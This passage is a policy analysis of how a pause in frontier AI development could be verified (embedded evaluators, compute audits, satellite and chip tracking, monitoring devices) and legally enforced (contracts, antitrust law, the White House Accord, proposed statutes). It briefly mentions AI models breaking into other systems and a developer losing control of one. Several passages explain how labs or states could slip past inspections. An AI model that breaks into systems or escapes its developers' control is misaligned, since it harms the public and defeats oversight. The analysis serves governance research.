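Governments have the same problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, notes that countries might refuse to restrict their own companies unless they can see their rivals behaving similarly. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, by tomsmilton, quotes Amodei as saying it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical adversaries.

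In its June essay, Anthropic treats detecting a violation as a lower standard than verifying compliance. One satellite photograph of an undeclared data centre is enough to detect a violation, but to verify compliance, the parties have to account for everything, including known data centres. A photograph can't show whether the chips inside a building are running a model for customers or training a new one.

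*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that each declared use of computing power is what its owner says it is, and they must rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. A pause among American companies depends mostly on checking known data centres, because a company's staff, suppliers and landlords know where its chips are. A treaty with China would also depend on finding hidden ones.

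### How likely detection has to be

Verification can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Let *G* be what a developer gains by cheating undetected, *L* what it loses overall if the others catch it, and *q* the chance that they do. Cheating is then worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL* on average, which is negative when

*q* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If *G* is 10 and *L* is 30, a cheat should expect to lose more than it gains once the chance of detection exceeds 25 percent. Three independent methods, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting a cheat, would be enough, since together they would have a 27 percent chance.

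The required chance of catching a cheater rises quickly with the gain from cheating. A developer that expects a secret lead to decide the whole race might put *G* at 90, and the others would then need a 75 percent chance of catching it. False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a developer that may lose *L* even if it complies has less reason to comply. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest developer 10 percent of the time, the required chance in the first example would rise from 25 to 32.5 percent.

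Gan (2026) applies the same logic to two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing its chance of success to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. A government would want this stricter standard if it feared that a rival might misjudge the odds or not care about them.

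### How soon the others have to find out

A cheat gains more the longer it goes unnoticed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, is doubling about every 3.6 months. A cheat that continued at this rate for *t* months would multiply the task length its models can complete by 2<sup>*t*/3.6</sup>.

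| Months of undetected work | Growth in task length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times |
| 3 | 1.8 times |
| 6 | 3.2 times |
| 12 | 10 times |

Six months of undetected work would therefore roughly triple task length. A secret project would probably progress more slowly, with fewer chips and staff, and at half the pace task length would grow only 1.8-fold. Task length is also an imperfect guide to commercial or military advantage. But if the value of cheating did triple, from 10 to 30, the chance of detection needed to deter it would rise from 25 to 50 percent.

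Detection also has to leave enough time for a response. In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because it has less and less left to copy. Countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that begins cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

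In the same example, deterring a cheat costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the first day. Gan made up the payoffs behind these dates for illustration, but the general point doesn't depend on them. It suggests that a long pause should include either inspections that tighten over time or an added limit on the growth of computing power.

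### Evaluators inside the companies

The most direct way to learn whether a company has stopped training a model is to work there. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators do this. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step for making any promise to pace development verifiable.

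Anthropic acted on this fairly quickly. On 18 September, it announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October, it announced that a team from METR had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto.

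Anthropic can still remove the evidence behind those conclusions. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a fair reason, but in a joint pause those developers would be the ones who needed convincing, and they would have to trust METR's judgement because they couldn't check it.

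Checking whether a company has paused is simpler than estimating how much AI is speeding up research, as METR had to do. Much of the redacted evidence in METR's study had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator checking a pause could report that a company had started no pretraining run above a certain size since 1 January, without revealing much about the company's methods.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison fails because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Funding is another weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic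 is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay the evaluator, Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better.

Bank supervisors get their authority from the law, so a bank that dislikes their findings can't make them leave. In November Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law, which would answer that part of Gyges's objection. But legal authority isn't always enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

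Embedded evaluators are the most useful way available now to verify a pause among companies that agree to admit them. They can read internal messages, watch training runs and ask researchers what they are working on. They are much less likely to find work that a company does elsewhere, and they can't check a developer that won't let them in.

### Matching the records to the chips

Auditors can also check a company's records of how it uses its computing power, such as the job logs in the AI Futures Project's disclosure plan. They start by comparing the logs with the number of chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If its logs account for only 65 million, the auditors need an explanation for the other 7 million.

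The gap might come from repairs and idle time, or from a secret training run. If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed, 7 million chip-hours is enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, ten times the limit on new training in the MIRI draft. A serious violation can therefore fit within a margin of error that looks small for a large company.

Once the totals match, auditors have to check that each job matches its log entry. They can pick some jobs at random and run them again. If 1 percent of the entries were false, rerunning 300 jobs would expose at least one false entry 95 percent of the time. A cheat would probably hide its work in a few very large jobs, so a job's chance of being picked should be proportional to the chip-hours it used.

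Checking a job by rerunning it is hard because the same program can give slightly different results each time. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the problem of recognising code and data designed to pass a partial rerun while concealing something else. These audits are ready for companies that broadly cooperate, especially alongside embedded evaluators who can question the staff. They aren't yet reliable against a state determined to deceive, and no audit of logs can find chips that the owner didn't declare.

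### Finding hidden data centres

Satellites can look for those missing chips without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well this works as facilities get smaller. The main clue is cooling equipment, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. The last column of the table adds how long H100 chips running at 40 percent of top speed would take to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

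| Chips, in H100 equivalents | Power | What a satellite can see | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a building of this size | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months |

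In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The test was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. Taken at face value, the result suggests that satellites would be much better for checking a pause at the frontier than for checking a strict treaty. A training run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take 1,000 chips about two and a half years, so a secret frontier project would need many more chips and a site large enough to see. But 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a supermarket could break the MIRI draft's limit in a month.

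Electricity records provide a second clue, since a data centre draws a large, steady load day and night, but so do some factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. Small data centres are also harder to check because there are so many. The estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite range from 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit all the sites above 10 megawatts in a year or two. They would need the host country's help to get reliable electricity records, so the method is less useful against the states most likely to hide something.

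Tracking the chips themselves is more promising. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at their factories could follow each new chip to a monitored data centre. The only hidden capacity would then be chips made before the agreement began.

The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They conclude that a country trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, although hiding one near 100,000 would be difficult.

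An agreement can give inspectors the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. Refusing a visit raises suspicion, and Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a breach. Inspectors who get in can very reliably check whether the chips have power. Confirming that a data centre is off is much easier than confirming that it is doing only permitted work, so a complete stop is easier to verify than a slowdown, though far fewer developers would agree to stop completely.

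### Devices on the chips and beside them

Chips that keep serving customers during a slowdown need closer monitoring. Security features built into a chip could record what it runs in a log for inspectors. In principle this gives a clearer view than any other method, but the inspectors have to trust whoever made the chip. China would have little reason to believe a log from hardware designed in California, and neither side could easily rule out a hidden flaw.

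Separate devices avoid some of that problem, because both sides can examine them before installing them on existing equipment. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips, so inspectors can compare it with the work the owner declared. Power meters and other sensors give a rougher check on whether a cluster is doing more work than its owner reports. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going into and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The recording gives inspectors evidence that the owner can't later alter, although it doesn't show whether the work was permitted.

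These devices are not ready to support an agreement between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both the built-in and the separate kinds until researchers make substantial progress. Engineers still have to design suitable taps and tamper-proof enclosures, then pay skilled attackers to try to defeat them. Nine months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly described the technology as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice."

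Once the new chips were designed, replacing the old ones would take more time. If the world's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, and every new chip had the right features, half of all computing power would have them after six months and three-quarters after a year. But the old chips would remain, and they were enough to train the previous year's frontier models. Any pause that begins in 2027 will probably have to rely more on people than on devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are fairly hopeful about this. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet.

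### People who might talk

A secret project needs staff, and any of them could report it. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all have long histories and could start almost at once. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it within a year. A project known to 200 people would have a 63 percent chance of exposure, which would easily satisfy the deterrence condition in the first example. If only 20 people knew, the chance would be below 10 percent. Automated research therefore weakens this method, because a company whose AI systems do most of the work can run a project with very few human witnesses.

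Staff are especially important for checking limits on research, because research needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run. The MIRI draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers for this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper, warns that research on verification could also guide evaders or help people who want to use the methods to do harm. A state that interviews its researchers regularly to enforce a pause could use the same interviews to find dissidents.

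Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, but they often can't show anyone else the proof. If the United States accused a Chinese laboratory on the word of a single informant, it could not publish the evidence without endangering that person, and other governments would have to decide whom to believe.

### What inspectors did under the INF Treaty

Anthropic's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987 to ban all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors visited the sites to check the list, then watched crews destroy 2,692 missiles by mid-1991.

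After that, inspectors checked that no banned missiles reappeared. At first they could demand up to 20 visits a year, and the host had to take them to a site within nine hours after they named it. This right covered only sites on the lists, so each side relied on satellites and spies to find any other sites. Inspectors also continuously watched the gates of one missile factory in each country for 13 years.

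The gate watch would transfer well to the few factories that make advanced chips, but most of the INF Treaty's other methods would not work for AI. The treaty banned the missiles completely, so finding even one proved a violation. AI chips would remain legal, so inspectors would have to find out what each cluster was doing, and more than 20 million of these chips exist. A destroyed missile also could not be recovered, whereas a developer can hide a copy of a finished model on a few disks.

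The treaty was also slow to deal with cheating. The gate watch and visits ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew only five years later. If two governments argued for five years about a secret AI project, its system would have overtaken every other model long before they finished.

### Checking without learning secrets

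American inspectors at the Soviet factory faced a problem that AI inspectors will face too. The factory made a permitted missile, the SS-25, which had a stage similar to one in the banned SS-20. The inspectors needed to know which missile was in each container, but the Soviet Union didn't want them to study the SS-25. The two countries agreed on an X-ray scanner that examined only enough of the missile to tell the two apart.

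An AI inspection could be similarly narrow. Baker and colleagues envisage small computing clusters that both sides can physically guard. In one version, a check would go as follows:

1. As a lab trains a model, it computes a short code from each saved copy of the model, its data and its program. Any later change to a file would change its code. The lab gives inspectors the codes and keeps the files.
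2. The inspectors choose a stretch of the training run at random.
3. The lab loads the files for that stretch into the guarded cluster, which confirms that they match the codes and runs the training again.
4. The cluster reports only whether the results agree, and the guards then erase its memory.

Without seeing the model or the method, the inspectors learn that the lab told the truth about that stretch. Both sides still have to trust the guarded cluster, so it should be small and simple enough for each to take apart. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is optimistic that tools like this could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

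Some secrets are harder to protect because they are what inspectors need to know. Gan cites a theory from the political scientists Coe and Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can make a country less safe. For example, a rival's air force could use a list of data centres meant for inspectors to find targets. The MIRI draft makes this worse by authorising attacks on data centres in some circumstances, so a government might hold back part of its list even if it fully intended to obey the limits.

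Devices that monitor chips carry a comparable risk if they can also switch the chips off. A country would be reluctant to run its hospitals and banks on hardware that a rival could disable during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. A first agreement could take the simpler option of using devices that can only monitor, and let people decide how to respond to the results.

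## Giving the agreement legal force

Once inspectors find a breach, the legal form of the promise determines who can make the offender stop or pay, and how quickly. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Form | Who can enforce it | How fast | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Usually nobody, though staff, customers and critics can apply pressure | At once, but only through reputation | It announces a new policy |
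| Private contract with deposits | The other signers, through an arbitrator or court | Days if a neutral agent holds the money; months or years in court | It gives notice under the contract or forfeits its deposit |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Days or weeks if the contract lets the auditor order a stop | It ends its own contract |
| Statute | A regulator and the courts | Days or weeks for an emergency order; longer after an appeal | It can't, unless lawmakers repeal the law or it moves its work abroad |
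| Treaty | Other governments, through sanctions or by ending their own restraint | Months or years | Its government withdraws, usually after a notice period |

A public pledge can have some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers, and shareholders can sue over false statements that affected the share price. Shareholder suits became a real possibility for Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. But these rules apply only to deception, so a company that changes its mind can usually avoid liability by announcing the change before it acts.

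A contract can put money at stake. Suppose four labs agree to pause for six months, and each leaves a deposit with a neutral agent. If an auditor confirms that one lab broke the agreement, the agent pays that lab's deposit to the other three. If secretly continuing is worth $4 billion to a lab whether or not it is caught, and the auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching it, the deposit must exceed $8 billion to deter cheating. The other labs could collect the money without winning a lawsuit, and the lab that cheated would have to sue to get it back.

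American courts generally refuse to enforce a payment meant as a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss, so the labs would have to show that a breach could plausibly cost the others $8 billion. That may be possible, since a lead is valuable and its loss is hard to price, but harm to the public probably wouldn't count toward the total.

The other labs could also ask a judge to order a lab that broke the agreement to stop training. But that lab could make a serious argument that the pause itself violated competition law, and courts don't usually enforce illegal contracts.

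### Why a pause may break antitrust law

Felstead begins with Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements. It prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides by itself to pause doesn't violate it.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. If all the bakeries in a town agree to bake half as many loaves, the price of bread will rise even if they never discuss prices. A joint pause has the same form, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. If a court classified it as a limit on output, the labs would lose without getting to explain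 the danger they were trying to avoid.

The classification isn't certain. Felstead quotes *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), where the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits *per se*. The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason to the limits on televised college football in that case, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, and it still struck the limits down. Labs could argue that safe frontier AI also needs some cooperation, but they would still need a justification the court would accept.

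Safety may not justify an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so a court could not decide otherwise for one industry.

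Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside any transaction. This seems to be the labs' best argument. A client who wants a safer bridge can hire a better engineer, but customers can't buy protection from a system that another company loses control of. A court could accept this argument and still conclude that Congress should deal with the problem.

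The features that make a pause reliable also make an illegal agreement easier to prove. Written commitments show that the labs agreed, notices and inspections document what they agreed to, and penalties confirm that the agreement restrained them. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but it would give rivals little reason to stop.

Felstead finds separate contracts with a common auditor easier to defend, because the labs make no promises directly to one another. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, and *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) adds to the risk. In that case, a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors, in a letter that named all eight. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had dealt with one another. It was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action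 and then took part.

An offer to slow down carries some antitrust risk even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its main rival to collude, after its chief executive described on a call with investors the terms on which the company would stop a price war. Valassis settled. A public promise to slow down if rivals do the same is structured similarly, although its safety purpose and the developers' requests for government involvement should help to distinguish it.

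Losing such a case could be expensive. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $2 less to each of 50 million subscribers for six months, their loss would be $600 million, and antitrust law would triple it to $1.8 billion. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court discourages labs from cooperating even when they might eventually win.

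### The lawsuit of September 2026

Customers sued in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the leaders of four companies endorsed a slower pace. Huamani (2026) describes the complaint in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

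The plaintiffs claim that the companies made most of their agreement in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis replied. They argue that such an agreement harms consumers, who get less for their subscriptions if companies progress more slowly than competition would require. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also allege the coordination began months earlier.

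The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety. His complaint is therefore as much about who decides on a slowdown as about whether one should happen.

The companies had not commented when Huamani reported the suit the next day. By early December there was no news of a formal answer or a ruling.

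The weakest part of the case is probably the evidence of an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest competitors agreed, not just that they behaved alike. The four leaders endorsed a direction without setting a speed, a date or a list of models. In response, the plaintiffs can cite *Interstate Circuit*, since each leader knew that Amodei was calling for joint action. But they would also have to show that the companies took part in a plan and that customers lost something, even though OpenAI and Google were still updating their models frequently in December.

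The vagueness that made the September statements weak commitments therefore helps the companies in court. If the companies signed a pause with dates, limits and penalties, the next plaintiffs would have a much easier case.

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. They may have had different activities in mind. Labs take much less legal risk by comparing ways of testing models than by agreeing on when to stop training them.

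### Guidance, exemptions and legal duties

The mildest remedy is guidance from the federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice and the FTC. They have opened a joint inquiry into how to treat collaboration among competitors, and Felstead wants the result to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason. A group of labs can also describe a specific plan to the Department of Justice and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan.

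Antitrust specialists seem to prefer this route. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of specialists about safety agreements that slow AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against competition after *Professional Engineers*. The Chamber is a business lobby and the panel was not a representative sample, but its members came from across the political spectrum.

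Some cooperation may need no new guidance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing avenues already leave companies more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. For example, a 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later extended, guarantees that courts will judge covered projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple. The law would suit a joint project on verification, but it wouldn't protect a pause because it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict what members research outside the project.

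Guidance describes how federal agencies intend to act, but it doesn't bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. Customers could therefore have filed the September lawsuit whatever the agencies had promised.

An exemption passed by Congress would bind them. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. The idea became much more controversial after the September statements. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law.

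The Trump administration was also hostile. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep competitors away (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity in asking for regulation and an exemption together (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

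Critics are right to worry about a broad antitrust exemption, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop products could easily discuss prices too. A narrow exemption could reduce that danger by covering only agreements that the companies publish, that depend on a defined safety test, and that expire after a year unless a regulator renews them. Officials could attend the meetings, and the companies would remain liable for any agreement on prices, customers or wages.

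The president could provide some protection without a new exemption. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to deal with threats to national defence, and gives companies that follow those agreements a defence against antitrust claims. The president would have to be willing to use this power, and officials would have to find that the agreement was necessary and that no less anticompetitive plan would work.

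Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that imposes the stop. A company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with its competitors, so the antitrust problem largely disappears. Such a law would also bind companies that refused to sign an agreement, which no antitrust exemption can do. Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger everyone (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

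A state could also impose the stop. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited growers' raisin sales, because the Sherman Act doesn't forbid restrictions on competition that a state itself imposes. California could rely on the same principle to impose a waiting period on AI developers, unless Congress overrode it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

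President Trump chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The accord calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. They check for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure that models don't break into other systems.
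2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn the measures into law, but the signatories accepted them regardless.

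None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A lab could follow all four and still double its training budget every month. The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that his vice president welcomed the preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

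Those involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies had already adopted several of the practices the accord recommends (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

The outside audits could still help with a later slowdown, because an auditor who already knows a company's controls could verify a pause sooner. The regular meetings would also give the companies a place to discuss one. But the White House's approval would not protect them from antitrust claims. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval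 gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it.

### Amodei's five principles

The outline for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November would create legal duties. The table follows Stanton's account of it.

| Principle | What the law would require | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Small |
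| Testing and auditing | Mandatory tests by government agencies or testers they license | The government could block a model's release, internal use or training |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly the same access as employees | None directly |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait before a much more capable model helps to build later ones | Slows each new generation |
| Pacing the frontier | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | Slows every company, by an amount that depends on the limit |

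The power to block training matters most for a pause because, unlike a power over commercial releases alone, it would let the government stop a model before it exists. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. However, a company could keep training while it contested an order. A law could prevent this by requiring the company to stop first and appeal afterwards, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days for deciding the appeal.

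Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed some of the enforcement powers. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would face civil penalties for false statements, and the authorities could block risky models. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. It would also partly answer the objection that Anthropic now chooses and pays its own evaluators.

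Lotz reported that Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. This matters for a slowdown because a weak federal law that overrode stronger state laws could leave developers with fewer limits than if there were no federal law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

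A ban would solve the antitrust problem completely and would not depend on any company's consent, but its list of traits would be hard to get right. The law could forbid systems that people already use if the list is too broad, as the title of Reason's article suggests, or let developers build something just as dangerous without the listed traits if it is too narrow. The narrower ban has a more precise target and overlaps with Amodei's fourth principle. But Amodei would limit the speed at which AI improves itself and forbid only full self-improvement without human involvement, so he and Casar could still disagree about how much AI may contribute to improving itself.

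### Laws that tighten when other countries follow

A national law binds only the companies under its jurisdiction, and American lawmakers may refuse to slow their own industry while China's continues. They could address this with a reciprocal clause, under which the law takes effect or becomes stricter once another country adopts the same rule. This would turn a conditional offer into law without waiting for a treaty. The AI Futures Project suggests that starting with domestic regulation before international coordination may be good, and a reciprocal clause could link the two.

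Congress passed a law of this kind in 1810, when Britain and France were at war and seizing American merchant ships. Macon's Bill No. 2 reopened trade with both countries. If one stopped interfering with American shipping and the other didn't follow within three months, the president would restore the trade ban against the other. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *The Brig Aurora* (1813), so Congress can make a law depend on what a foreign government does.

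The same law also shows how such a clause can fail. Napoleon's government announced that it was lifting its restrictions, and President James Madison accepted the announcement. The United States then stopped importing from Britain, but France kept seizing American ships. A clause about AI should therefore require inspectors to confirm that the other country is enforcing its rule, since publishing a law is weak evidence of enforcement.

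The wording also has to avoid a circular condition. If the American and Chinese laws each take effect only once the other is in force, neither ever will. Instead, each law should depend on the other's *enactment*, with both taking effect on a set date afterwards.

A waiting period suits this design well, because both governments can state it as a number. An American statute could work as follows:

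- Every frontier developer waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.
- The wait rises to 60 days on the ninetieth day after China enacts the same rule, provided that inspectors in both countries have started work.
- If inspectors confirm that either country has stopped enforcing its rule, the other's wait returns to 14 days until enforcement resumes.

China would know what it would gain by passing the law, and American companies would face only a short wait until it did. Since China is behind, a longer wait in the United States should be worth something to Beijing. The clause should also specify who decides whether the conditions are met. If only the president can decide, a president who dislikes the law could refuse to issue a decision. Congress could therefore set a deadline and require published reasons.

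Some of the other proposals suit a reciprocal clause better than others. Amodei's limit on industry-wide progress could tighten in the same way, but the two countries would first have to agree on how to measure capability. His requirements for risk assessments, tests and evaluators are useful without foreign participation, so making them conditional would only delay them. As Stanton reports them, none of the five principles is conditional on another country's actions. Amodei relies instead on export controls, better security and blocks on China's remote access to data centres to keep the American lead while companies slow down.

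The clause could determine how long a ban lasts. For example, Congress could pause advanced AI development unconditionally for six months, about the length of the estimated American lead, and extend the pause only if China had adopted its own by then. That would partly answer the objection that a ban lets China overtake the United States, but it would also mean that the pause ended after six months if China refused.

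Companies could also add a reciprocal clause to the White House Accord, promising to slow down once foreign companies did. The clause would have no more legal force than the rest of the accord, and without an antitrust exemption it would expose the signatories to claims that the present text mostly avoids.

### What the next Congress could pass

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said they would make AI a top priority and were working on comprehensive legislation, according to Stanton. But a majority isn't enough to pass most bills, which need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house.

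The experts Stanton interviewed disagree about the chances. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes and thinks a bipartisan override is unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, believes Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing and may work with Democrats.

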